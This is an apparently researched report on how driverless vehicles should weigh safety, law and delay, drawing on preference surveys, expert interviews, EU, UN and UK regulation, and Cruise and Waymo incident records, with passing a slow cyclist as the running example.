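The law and the vehicle's condition matter much more when nobody is likely to die, so a ranking taken from crash dilemmas would probably undervalue the law in ordinary traffic. Arrival time gets a low rating in both columns, although saving time is the only reason to pass the cyclist on the narrow road. Participants argued that safety should come first, but time can rank below safety without being left out.

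About half the participants thought the list was incomplete, and Gros and colleagues added energy efficiency and harm to the surroundings from their suggestions. Social status came last here but fifth in the Moral Machine. The researchers suggest that their students were more progressive, and that a forced choice between two victims may push people to use a feature they would rather ignore. Ratings have the opposite weakness, since a participant can give every consideration a 5 without having to say what to give up.

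Cecchini, Dubljević and colleagues have also tried to move from trolley cases to realistic traffic. In their Agent-Deed-Consequences model, as Gros and colleagues summarise it, people make moral judgments by assessing the character of the person acting, the act and its results together.

This approach is promising for everyday driving, where outcomes are often too slight to explain people's reactions. Two drivers might cross the double yellow line at the same point on an otherwise empty road to pass a bicycle, one after waiting patiently at a distance and the other after pressing up behind it. The crossing and its outcome are the same, but many people would judge the second driver more harshly. A vehicle has no character in the usual sense, so its earlier behaviour or its maker's motives might have to stand in for it. Gros and colleagues object that the three components are too broad for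 an engineer to know what to measure.

### Turning choices into weights

Choice experiments make respondents face trade-offs that they can avoid when giving ratings. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, December 2025) used a choice experiment to estimate an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores each possible action by its moral features.

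Researchers recruited 89 people on a university campus in the Netherlands and excluded two for failing checks. Most were students aged 18 to 24. Each answered 24 questions, choosing between two actions by a vehicle or rejecting both. Every action had a level from 1 to 4 on each of six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the vehicle's action and environmental harm.

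The researchers then fitted a multinomial logit model. It gives each level of each attribute a number of points, adds up an action's points to get its utility, U, and converts utilities into probabilities:

P(choose A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B) + e^U(neither))

With only two options, this is the same formula as in preference learning, and the software fits the points to people's choices in much the same way. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how many points an action loses when an attribute goes from its first level to its last. Critical questions involved a severe injury or a death, and non-critical ones a minor injury or none.

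| Change | Non-critical | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm: none to minor, or severe to fatal | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Psychological harm: none to severe, or moderate to severe | 2.01 | 0.55 |
| Responsibility: victim fully to blame, to victim pushed into danger | 0.68 | 1.47 |
| Age: over 80, to a child | 0.32 | 1.30 |
| Legality: fully legal, to a severe violation | 1.01 | 1.87 |
| Environmental harm: minimal to high | 0.66 | 0.60 |

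The columns come from separate models, whose units depend partly on how consistently people answered. A larger number in one column therefore does not necessarily mean that people cared more. The same problem arises when comparing the scales of two moral views.

Within the critical column, legality has the largest effect. A vehicle that obeys the law and kills someone gets −0.70 points, while one that runs a red light and severely injures the same person gets 0.45 − 1.87 = −1.42. Taken literally, the model predicts that about two-thirds of people would prefer the death. Probably few people would defend that preference on reflection, and every participant said that physical harm should always count. The estimates are imprecise and many of them overlap, so the result may come from the small sample or from how the scenarios combined attributes. In either case, a manufacturer should not put these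 weights in a car.

Gros and colleagues have a rule that puts physical harm first, but it doesn't prevent this result. Under the rule, any action that causes at most a minor injury is better than any action that causes a severe injury or a death, and everything else depends on the weights. The researchers based the rule on a pilot with ten people, and the main experiment didn't test it, because no question offered a choice between the two groups of actions. The rule also ignores probability, so an action certain to break someone's finger would always be better than one with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone.

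### How well the weights fit

Gros and colleagues describe their models' fit as strong, reporting a rho-squared of 0.43 for the critical model and 0.46 for the non-critical one. This measure is 0 for a model that assigns all three answers equal probability and 1 for a perfect model. But participants rejected both actions only 3.4% of the time, and a model based on that rate alone would already score about 0.26, so the attributes account for the rest of each score.

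Prediction is a better test. The researchers removed overlapping attribute levels, fitted the simpler models to four-fifths of the choices and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating this five times. The models predicted 63.8% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The attributes clearly influence people's choices, but the models still got more than a third of them wrong.

In the cyclist case, the model's prediction depends heavily on which attributes the researchers include. Driving on the wrong side of the road is one of their examples of a severe violation, so crossing the line takes 1.01 points off that option's score. Suppose nobody gets hurt, and waiting causes the cyclist moderate distress, which takes 0.55 off the score for waiting. The model then predicts that 61% of people would have the vehicle wait. If crossing counts only as a minor infraction, the prediction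 is almost exactly 50%. Neither prediction would change if the passenger's delay were 20 minutes instead of ten seconds, because the researchers left out arrival time after participants in earlier experiments rated it less relevant.

### What averaging hides

The participants often disagreed. Gros and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Alpha was 0.29, and researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Gros and colleagues argue that the low figure reflects real differences in values more than careless answers. That is plausible, since most participants passed the attention checks, but it means that the weights are averages that may not match any one person's views.

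The average survey response can hide a disagreement that a city might be able to resolve. Suppose half of a city's residents think a vehicle should wait one minute before passing a slow cyclist, and the other half think it should wait 15. The average is eight minutes. A vehicle that waited that long would annoy the first group almost as much as one that waited 15 minutes, and the second group would still think it was breaking the law. If the city knew about both groups, and not only the average, it could look for something both might accept, such as a place for the cyclist to pull in.

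The result of merging responses also depends on who takes part. National samples in the Moral Machine ranged from 101 people to 448,125, so a simple average over all decisions would mostly reflect the countries with the most participants. The voting system built on those data estimates a separate set of weights for each of its 1.3 million voters, from about 14 choices each, and then merges these into one summary model. This makes it quick to find a winner but discards the disagreement between voters that the individual weights captured.

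Other methods preserve some of the disagreement among respondents. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), also based on Moral Machine answers, represents a group's norms as a distribution of individual weights. The latent class model of Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus keeps groups separate and converts each group's share into a degree of confidence. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) argues for treating disagreement as moral uncertainty in this way because a machine that follows a single theory is unlikely to be right when opinions differ widely.

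Keeping the groups separate lets a minority's strong objection count for more than a majority's mild preference, if the groups' scales are comparable. Somebody still has to choose between voting, bargaining and expected choiceworthiness to decide what the vehicle should do. Gros and colleagues recommend latent classes as a next step, though reliably identifying small groups would require many more than 87 people.

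### Experts on ordinary driving

Interviews can bring out reasons that a questionnaire's designers did not think of. The Delft study that put the cyclist case to 18 specialists began with open questions about what a vehicle should consider when planning a manoeuvre. Suryana and colleagues sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons:

- Six concern society: obeying traffic rules, behaving in ways that others see as legitimate, fairness, the environment, local norms, and acceptance by users and the public.
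- Two concern the trip: efficiency and comfort.
- Two concern other road users: minimising risk, and communicating with people and anticipating what they will do.
- Three concern control: monitoring the road continuously, warning a driver before handing over, and allowing for lapses of attention.

A single category, such as safety, can support opposite actions. One specialist expected the vehicle to stay behind the cyclist because overtaking is risky, while another thought it should overtake because a slow vehicle disrupts traffic and creates risk. A planner with a single weight for safety would not capture this disagreement about what makes the road dangerous.

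Views of the law were equally mixed. One specialist wanted vehicles to obey the rules at roundabouts even where local drivers ignore them, but to match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the speed limit would be more dangerous. Safety could be the reason for both opinions, and they conflict only if obeying the law is a value in itself.

Suryana and colleagues draw three pieces of advice about the cyclist from the interviews. Safety always comes first. If strictly obeying the law would reduce comfort or efficiency or harm the environment, the vehicle should do what is practical, as long as safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, and any departure from it should be limited and justified.

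This advice is sensible but doesn't settle the hard questions of how much risk is acceptable and how long a vehicle should wait before a departure is justified. Passing always adds some risk, and another specialist remarked that a vehicle aiming for zero risk might never move. The Delft group had to set such limits itself when it built its reasons-based supervisor.

The interviews are also weaker evidence for passing than they may seem. The researchers asked what the road users in the video would do next, and only some specialists went on to say what the vehicle should do. Five expected a person to take the wheel and overtake, which is realistic for a car with a driver but offers no guidance for a vehicle without one.

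### Why experts change their minds

In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts about crash dilemmas. Thirty-three had direct experience of developing autonomous vehicles, and three worked for regulators. In one case, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of a car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewer changed the details, for example by adding people or making somebody a child, and asked whether the expert still agreed with their original answer.

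| Response to the changes | Experts |
|---|---|
| Kept their view in both cases | 13 |
| Changed it in both | 8 |
| Changed it only in the blind-bend case | 6 |
| Changed it only in the boulder case | 2 |
| Wavered without settling on a new view | 11 |
| Avoided the question | 6 |

Only 13 of the 46 kept the same answer throughout. Some of the others may have changed theirs because the interviewer was persistent, but an answer that changes after a few minutes' discussion is a poor basis for software that will run for years. Public surveys normally record only the first answer.

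Seventeen experts cited the number of lives at stake, the most common reason for changing or keeping a view. Some argued on practical grounds that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so steering away from the group is safer even if nobody counts lives. Ten experts thought obeying the rules mattered most. One of them argued that a programmer who starts listing exceptions to staying in lane will "soon run out of lists".

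Responsibility mattered most in the boulder case. Eight experts refused to let the car swerve, no matter how many people were inside, because the occupants had accepted the risk of travelling and the pedestrian had not. One applied this reasoning to children too, arguing that their parents had accepted the risk for them. That argument is much less convincing, since a child on a school bus has no more choice than a child on the pavement. Five experts thought a person's character or value to society should count, and three would always protect the occupant.

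Milford and colleagues varied the details from one expert to the next, so their counts do not measure how strongly experts weigh lives against rules. The interviews are more useful for learning the experts' reasons. Most of the experts came from Western countries.

### Where the answers clash

The sharpest disagreement is about how much to protect passengers. The Americans surveyed in 2015 approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger for ten pedestrians but did not want to buy them. Milford and colleagues cite a later survey by Sui in which 460 people protected themselves when they imagined being in the car, but chose to save more lives when only pedestrians were in danger. The eight experts who refused to swerve would let a full vehicle hit the boulder to protect one pedestrian, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to save more lives and gave pedestrians only slight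 priority over passengers.

Participants' statements about the law conflicted with their choices in the experiment. Only 13% said that legality should always count, and 21% said it never should, yet the model of their choices showed a strong aversion to illegal actions. Participants also had doubts about using age, but chose as though it mattered. These choices may reveal values that people are reluctant to admit, or people may have used whatever information they were given. A designer who assumes the first explanation could build in a prejudice that the participants reject.

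Expertise doesn't resolve these conflicts either. Engineers know better than the public whether a group is harder to predict than one person, and lawyers know what a double yellow line forbids. But the five experts who would weigh people by their character have no special knowledge of whose life is worth more, so their views deserve no more weight than those of the students who gave social status the lowest rating of all.

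Asking people what they would buy helps to forecast sales, though not very reliably, and gives little evidence of what is fair to a cyclist who will never own the car. Asking people what they morally approve of gives better evidence of which rules the public would regard as legitimate. Experts can identify rules that are unworkable or would have side effects.

None of these studies measured how long people think a vehicle should wait behind a bicycle before crossing the line. Researchers could measure this with a choice experiment that varies the delay, the passing distance and the view ahead, and could report cyclists' and drivers' answers separately. In the Dutch sample, 36% mainly cycled and 8% mainly drove, so its average answer could differ a good deal from the average in a city where almost everyone drives.

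## What laws and official guidance require

Laws show what governments have been willing to require of autonomous vehicle makers. They are weaker evidence of public agreement, because officials, experts and manufacturers shape most of the wording, and a vague clause may mean only that the drafters disagreed. The main texts are fairly firm that a vehicle may not choose victims by their personal characteristics and must obey traffic law. They give manufacturers much more freedom to decide how to balance safety, delay and courtesy within the law.

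### Dilemmas and personal characteristics

Germany was the first country to address crash dilemmas officially. According to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, spent ten months on the task. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), holds that no one can program a vehicle in advance to resolve every choice between one life and another. As iMOVE summarises the rules, vehicles must damage property rather than injure people and, if an accident is unavoidable, must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

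The commission also rejected offsetting victims against one another, yet it accepted that a general programming policy to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. These positions are hard to combine, but one way to reconcile them is to consider when the decision is made. Before anyone knows who will be involved in a crash, a policy that reduces injuries lowers everyone's risk. Once a car is heading for five particular people, steering towards a sixth sacrifices that person for the others. But software written under the general policy will still be running when the car meets those six people, so the distinction gives an engineer little help.

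A 2021 German law turned some of these rules into technical requirements. The Library of Congress (2021) reports that a driverless vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If injury is unavoidable, the system may not weight people by characteristics such as age or sex. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* notes that the law does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments, so a planner that counts lives is not clearly illegal. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) argues that ethical conventions, company measures or further laws must settle several questions the act leaves open.

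The European Union applied a similar ban to all its members in 2022. Regulation 2022/1426, available on EUR-Lex, forbids weighting by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also bars vehicles from putting the lives of people inside ahead of the lives of people outside. Geisslinger's planner would probably satisfy the ban because it ignores age and gender, but the sample ranking that Evans and colleagues used would not. Their "threshold egoism" profile would also be doubtful, because it puts passengers first at lower speeds.

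The same clause does not stop a manufacturer from doing the reverse and putting people outside the car ahead of its passengers, although the Americans surveyed in 2015 were reluctant to buy such a car.

A draft in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) asks vehicles to be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people, which requires noticing some of the characteristics that the German and European bans exclude. The draft and the bans can coexist, because leaving a child more room is different from choosing to hit an adult instead. A child is also more likely to run into the road, so the extra room may reflect a higher probability of collision rather than a higher value on the child's life. However, a planner that continuously distributes risk has no clear boundary between ordinary driving and a dilemma. If its cost function gives more weight to children's injuries,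 that weight will still apply when a crash becomes unavoidable, unless engineers switch it off.

### How much risk, and for whom

A European Commission expert group treated dilemmas as part of a wider question about sharing risk. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), made 20 recommendations, all listed in AIhub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2020). They include redressing inequalities in vulnerability among road users and managing dilemmas through principles of risk distribution. According to Robohub's *Ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, the group wanted the same fairness to apply in dilemmas as in ordinary traffic.

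Little of this became binding. The 2022 regulation provides that a vehicle's strategy for avoiding collisions "should" take vulnerability into account, whereas most of its other requirements use "shall". The regulation doesn't specify how much of the total risk a cyclist may bear.

The regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as an example figure for total risk. The EU limits most fully automated vehicle types to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 such vehicles each drove ten hours a day, they would operate for about 5.5 million hours a year, which at the example rate corresponds to roughly one death every two years. Manufacturers may propose another measure. Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* that the manufacturer chooses the criteria and must justify them.

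Average risk across a fleet could hide dangerous behaviour, such as passing cyclists too closely on a few narrow roads. EU rules partly guard against this. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) explains that a manufacturer must show that its system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A company therefore cannot make up for risky overtaking with very safe motorway driving. But within a scenario, the comparison covers passengers and other road users together, so lower risk for passengers could still offset higher risk for cyclists.

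The British draft deals with that problem more directly, stating that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". To apply this, the government will need separate figures for cyclists, and it accepts that early British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results. Official tests may not fill the gap. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised the draft EU rules because their tests concentrated on encounters with other vehicles, even though the rules would cover city streets.

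### The competent and careful driver

New United Nations rules require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China and others may use for their own laws. After the vote in June 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the binding version on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

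Regulators have not defined the competent and careful driver in numbers. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the idea, with no method ranked above another. A manufacturer could compare its vehicle with a model of a human driver that includes a reaction time, or assess whether the vehicle behaves as good drivers are expected to. A reaction-time model is suitable for judging how a vehicle responds when a car cuts in suddenly, but not for deciding how patient it should be behind a bicycle.

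Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the same standard, that of a competent and careful driver. The Law Commissions had considered this standard and two others: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a driver who is safer than average. Respondents agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. When the government later proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Participants in government workshops often found the phrase ambiguous. They could easily describe good driving as a set of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards, but not as a crash rate.

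The ten draft British principles follow that approach. They include obeying traffic law, behaving predictably and interacting safely with vulnerable road users. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. According to the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), ministers plan to put a final version before Parliament in 2027. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), CMS expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of that year. The draft does not rank the principles, so if predictability and consideration for a cyclist point to different actions, a developer has to choose between them.

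American manufacturers have objected to the UN wording. In comments to the federal safety regulator, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) argues that nobody can yet measure competent and careful driving, and that a ban on causing collisions ignores the limits of sensors and brakes. It prefers a test of "unreasonable risk". Companies would benefit from an easier standard, but they are right that the UN standard lacks a baseline. Their alternative has the same weakness, because someone still has to decide which risks are unreasonable.

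### Whether the vehicle may cross the line

Most of these texts contain an answer to the slow-cyclist case, at least when the passenger's lateness is the only reason to pass.

| Text | May the vehicle cross to save time? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 | Its rules on dilemmas do not apply | Nobody specified |
| German law, 2021 | No, because it can lawfully wait | The legislature |
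| EU expert group, 2020 | Perhaps, after a study of possible exceptions | Lawmakers and researchers |
| EU regulation, 2022 | Only where national traffic law allows it | National lawmakers |
| UN rules, 2026 | Only where local traffic law allows it | Local or national lawmakers |
| British draft principles, 2026 | Only if the cyclist is slow enough | Parliament, through traffic law |

Under the German law, a vehicle that can continue only by breaking traffic law must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, the stable stop described earlier. A vehicle behind a moving bicycle can continue lawfully, so it has to wait, and the law does not provide for a human to decide otherwise. If a broken-down truck blocks the road, the only way forward might be across the line. The vehicle can then propose a manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, a remote operator with legal duties, who decides whether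 to approve the manoeuvre.

In Britain the outcome depends on the cyclist's speed, because the exception that one of the Delft specialists mentioned covers cyclists riding below 10 miles per hour. A cyclist riding at half the vehicle's speed would fall under the exception if the vehicle had been travelling below 20 miles per hour, but not if it had been travelling at 30. This rule has a practical advantage over most of the formal designs, because the vehicle can measure speed and does not need to estimate how much the passenger's meeting matters.

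The Act itself is slightly more flexible. It treats a vehicle as driving legally if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This standard makes sense for occasional mistakes, such as misreading a worn sign. It would be hard to extend to software that deliberately crosses a solid line whenever the wait exceeds two minutes, because that software is certain to commit an infraction in that situation.

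Under the British draft, a manufacturer could not argue that a vehicle meets the standard by copying competent and careful drivers who cross the line when the road is empty. When developers use data from human drivers, the draft requires those drivers to be unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, which excludes anyone who crosses illegally, however carefully. The UN rules could leave more room for the argument because they list compliance with traffic rules and the human comparison as separate requirements, but a vehicle must still meet both.

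The main disagreement is between the binding texts and the EU expert group, which recommended reviewing traffic rules and investigating exceptions for automated vehicles. Two years later, the EU regulation required compliance with traffic rules and included no general exception. The official interpretations that Ciuffo and colleagues published in 2024 and 2025 offer no guidance on the regulation's paragraphs about traffic rules and unavoidable collisions.

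The vehicle must also consider the traffic behind it. The EU regulation requires it to adapt to surrounding traffic, for instance by not disrupting the flow, and the UN draft has a similar clause on unreasonable disruption. Waiting behind a bicycle probably complies with both, because a human driver who obeyed the line would cause the same delay. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) includes a British proposal to clarify that normal interactions may require other road users to change speed.

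In the United States, legal requirements vary by state. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, only asked for comments on the UN template in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). States and cities write traffic law, so the Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers it impracticable to approve a different version of the software for every jurisdiction. It adds that traffic laws often call for judgment. A duty to leave a safe distance does, but the rule on solid double lines is about as clear as any traffic law.

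California's rules on driverless deployment, adopted in 2018, required manufacturers to certify that their vehicles would follow traffic law except when necessary to enhance safety. Under that wording, a vehicle could cross the line to avoid hitting the cyclist but not to save the passenger time, and Gerdes now defends the same position. During testing, a person can make the choice. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV expects a test driver to watch the road and take over immediately when safety requires it. The state can also restrict a whole fleet, as it did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026.

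China's approach to testing is more detailed. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a Chinese method that has 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria and applies the same traffic rules to automated vehicles as to human drivers. At a UN meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative said that the country's regulation builds on the UN template and adds more detailed provisions. China also issued ethics guidance for developers of driving automation in 2025, but such guidance does not change traffic law. A long list of criteria makes violations easier to find, but it does not help in choosing between two lawful actions that suit different people, such as following at different distances.

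UN News reports that the UN rules are meant partly to prevent "fragmented national approaches". They cannot prevent them in the cyclist case, because the rules refer back to local traffic law. The same car could have to wait behind the cyclist on one side of a border and be allowed to pass on the other.

Regulators may also find it hard to learn what vehicles do. The EU regulation lists the start and end of an intentional lane crossing among the events a vehicle records, but the vehicle has to store them only if they occur within 30 seconds before certain other events, such as a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or an aborted lane change. The regulation would not require a vehicle to keep a record of crossing the line behind a cyclist without incident.

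### Writing down value choices

Where the law allows more than one action, regulators can still ask developers to explain their choice. Two voluntary standards encourage such explanations. IEEE 7000, published in 2021 by an engineering association, sets out a process in which developers consult the people a system will affect, identify the values at stake and turn those values into requirements they can trace through the design. ISO 39003, published in 2023, gives guidance on ethical considerations for autonomous vehicles but does not specify which decisions a vehicle should make. A company could follow either standard and still give the cyclist's comfort very little weight, but a reviewer could see that it had done so and whether it had consulted any cyclists.

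SAE International's *Framing Rules of the Road Compliance for Driving Automation Systems* (2026) notes that traffic rules often contain subjective terms, which engineers have to translate into testable requirements. If the law requires drivers to leave "enough" room, someone has to decide whether that means 1 metre or 1.5 metres. This choice is a value judgment as well as a technical one, since a wider gap delays the passenger and may push the vehicle further into the oncoming lane.

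The UN rules and the British system both rely on a safety case, a structured argument in which a manufacturer makes claims about its vehicle and supports them with evidence. In *A Safety-Case Approach to the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Catherine Menon and Rob Alexander proposed using this method for ethical decisions too. Applied to the cyclist on a British road, such a case might look like this:

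- **Claim:** when the law permits it, the vehicle passes slow cyclists without exposing them or oncoming drivers to unreasonable risk.
- **Argument:** the vehicle passes only if it can see far enough ahead, leaves a set gap and has waited for a set time.
- **Evidence:** track tests of its sensors, simulations of oncoming traffic, and reports from cyclists whom it has passed.

Engineers can test the sensors and the gap, but the waiting time is harder to support because the surveys did not cover it. An honest safety case would present the waiting time as a judgment, name who made it and explain what would lead the company to change it.

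The EU requires a manufacturer's safety analysis to cover how the vehicle makes decisions, interacts with other road users and complies with national traffic rules. The approval authority then spot-checks whether the argument is understandable and logical. The manufacturer keeps much of the detailed analysis, which it must open to inspectors but need not publish. The British government considered making explainability one of its principles but decided to deal with it elsewhere.

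Checking whether a manufacturer's argument is logical may not determine which values it should include. One manufacturer could argue that passing a cyclist promptly spares them from having a car close behind, and another that staying well back is safer for everyone. If traffic law permits both, an authority could reasonably approve both vehicles, and the cyclist could not tell which one was approaching.

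## Records of driverless vehicles in unfamiliar situations

Most public records of driverless cars exist because something went wrong. A crash or a run of complaints may start an investigation, and manufacturers must file a recall report with the US regulator, NHTSA, for a safety defect. The best-documented cases come from two robotaxi companies, Cruise and Waymo. The records of these cases include details that surveys and simulations lack, such as what a car's software misread and which of its priorities the company later changed.

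### A pull-over that injured a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. Fortune (2024) reports that the robotaxi ran over her and stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact. The robotaxi then pulled over with the woman still underneath and dragged her 20 feet, causing severe injuries.

A Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. Pulling over is often a sensible fallback because it clears the lane, but no plausible moral view would favour it with a person under the car, so the system's error was mainly factual. General Motors, which owned Cruise, commissioned an analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the system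 was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Exponent also concluded that a human driver would have done better.

The designers had made a value judgment about what a car should do after a crash it may have interpreted incorrectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in the lane carries a 2% chance of a second crash with a harm of 10, while pulling over with someone under the car causes a harm of 100. Staying then has an expected harm of 0.2, so pulling over is better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 0.2%. It is hard to be that certain using sensors that have just been through a collision.

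California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the company later lost many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. Much of the trouble came from what Cruise had told officials. In early contacts with some regulators, it said only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Anyone who relied on that description would have counted this as a case of a car stopping correctly. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, the evidence did not establish that staff meant to deceive regulators. They had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that the firm's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that its report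 covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'.

A Waymo car responded differently to a collision in January 2026, which the US National Transportation Safety Board describes in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A nine-year-old girl hurried into the road between queuing cars near a school in Santa Monica. The Waymo, which had nobody aboard, braked from 17 miles per hour, hit her and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote operator called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. Waiting to move the car blocks the lane for longer, but it gives someone time to find out where the injured person is.

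Before the crash, the car was traveling at 17 miles per hour, within the 25 mph limit. A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact, a distance that a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. The speed limit does not settle whether 17 mph was slow enough beside a line of cars dropping off children. Himmelreich urged philosophers to study everyday decisions of this kind.

### When every car asks for help at once

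Waymo calls the kind of help the operator gave in Santa Monica "remote assistance." In an uncertain situation, a car can send an operator a question and wait for the reply. The operator sees live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to *Waymo san francisco power outage*, a news report reposted by techyes.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many questions in a short time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power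 cut also knocked out cellular networks, so cars can lose the ability to ask for help when they most need it.

A small increase in demand can produce a long queue. Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds to answer a question, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 questions a minute, most cars get a quick reply. At 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another five minutes. A company that plans its staffing for an average day assumes that cars will need help at different times, but a power cut makes many of them need it at once.

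Stanford CIS describes images from that day of waiting robotaxis blocking each other, and points out that staff may need to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the system handles each car and each request for help independently.

Caution at each junction conflicted with keeping the streets clear, above all for emergency vehicles. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its service was young. An unnecessary check does little harm when one car requests it at a quiet junction, but much more when a hundred cars are requesting checks and an ambulance is behind one of them. Fixed confidence thresholds, like the ones in Rakow and colleagues' motorway example, don't account for this, because the right threshold depends partly on how many other vehicles are requesting checks.

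Waymo paused the service during the power cut, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving its software more information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency plans. If cars send fewer questions to people, queues should be shorter, but people will have fewer chances to catch mistakes. Waymo's account does not give the number of questions, the length of the delays or the error rate it expects after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shorter queues justify having fewer human checks.

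An earthquake would be a harder test, because it could damage roads as well as cut power and phone service. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the Carnegie Mellon engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that robotaxis could handle one. That seems reasonable, since Waymo usually handles unfamiliar situations by having the car ask a person for help, and the car may have no connection after an earthquake.

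### School buses and a misplaced courtesy

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove past it while children could still be crossing.

Waymo explained the cause in its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how cars predicted what others were about to do. After the update, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and moved on to let it go.

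The software traded off courtesy to the bus against the safety of the children using it. Hardly anyone would put courtesy first if asked directly, but the features had been in earlier versions too, and the problem appeared only when the predictions changed. A bad ranking of values can therefore go unnoticed for a long time, until an update elsewhere in the software makes it matter. A written rulebook, like the one Censi and colleagues propose, might have helped because a reviewer could compare the two rules before a car encountered a situation where both applied.

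Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they no longer put avoiding delay to others ahead of staying stopped for school buses. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault. Before deciding on a recall, its safety board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That comparison is relevant to how dangerous the fault was, but the fact that people often break this law is a poor reason to tolerate the same violation by software that a company can correct in two weeks.

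The incidents continued. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from a regulator (Topka, 2025), says that Austin's school district had counted 19 and asked Waymo to stop driving at the usual pick-up and drop-off times. The district said that Waymo refused, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. It also described a video from 1 December, after the update, in which a Waymo passed a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute. Agreeing to the request would have meant fewer trips for Waymo but removed the risk at the hours when most children are boarding, and the district and the company evidently weighed these differently.

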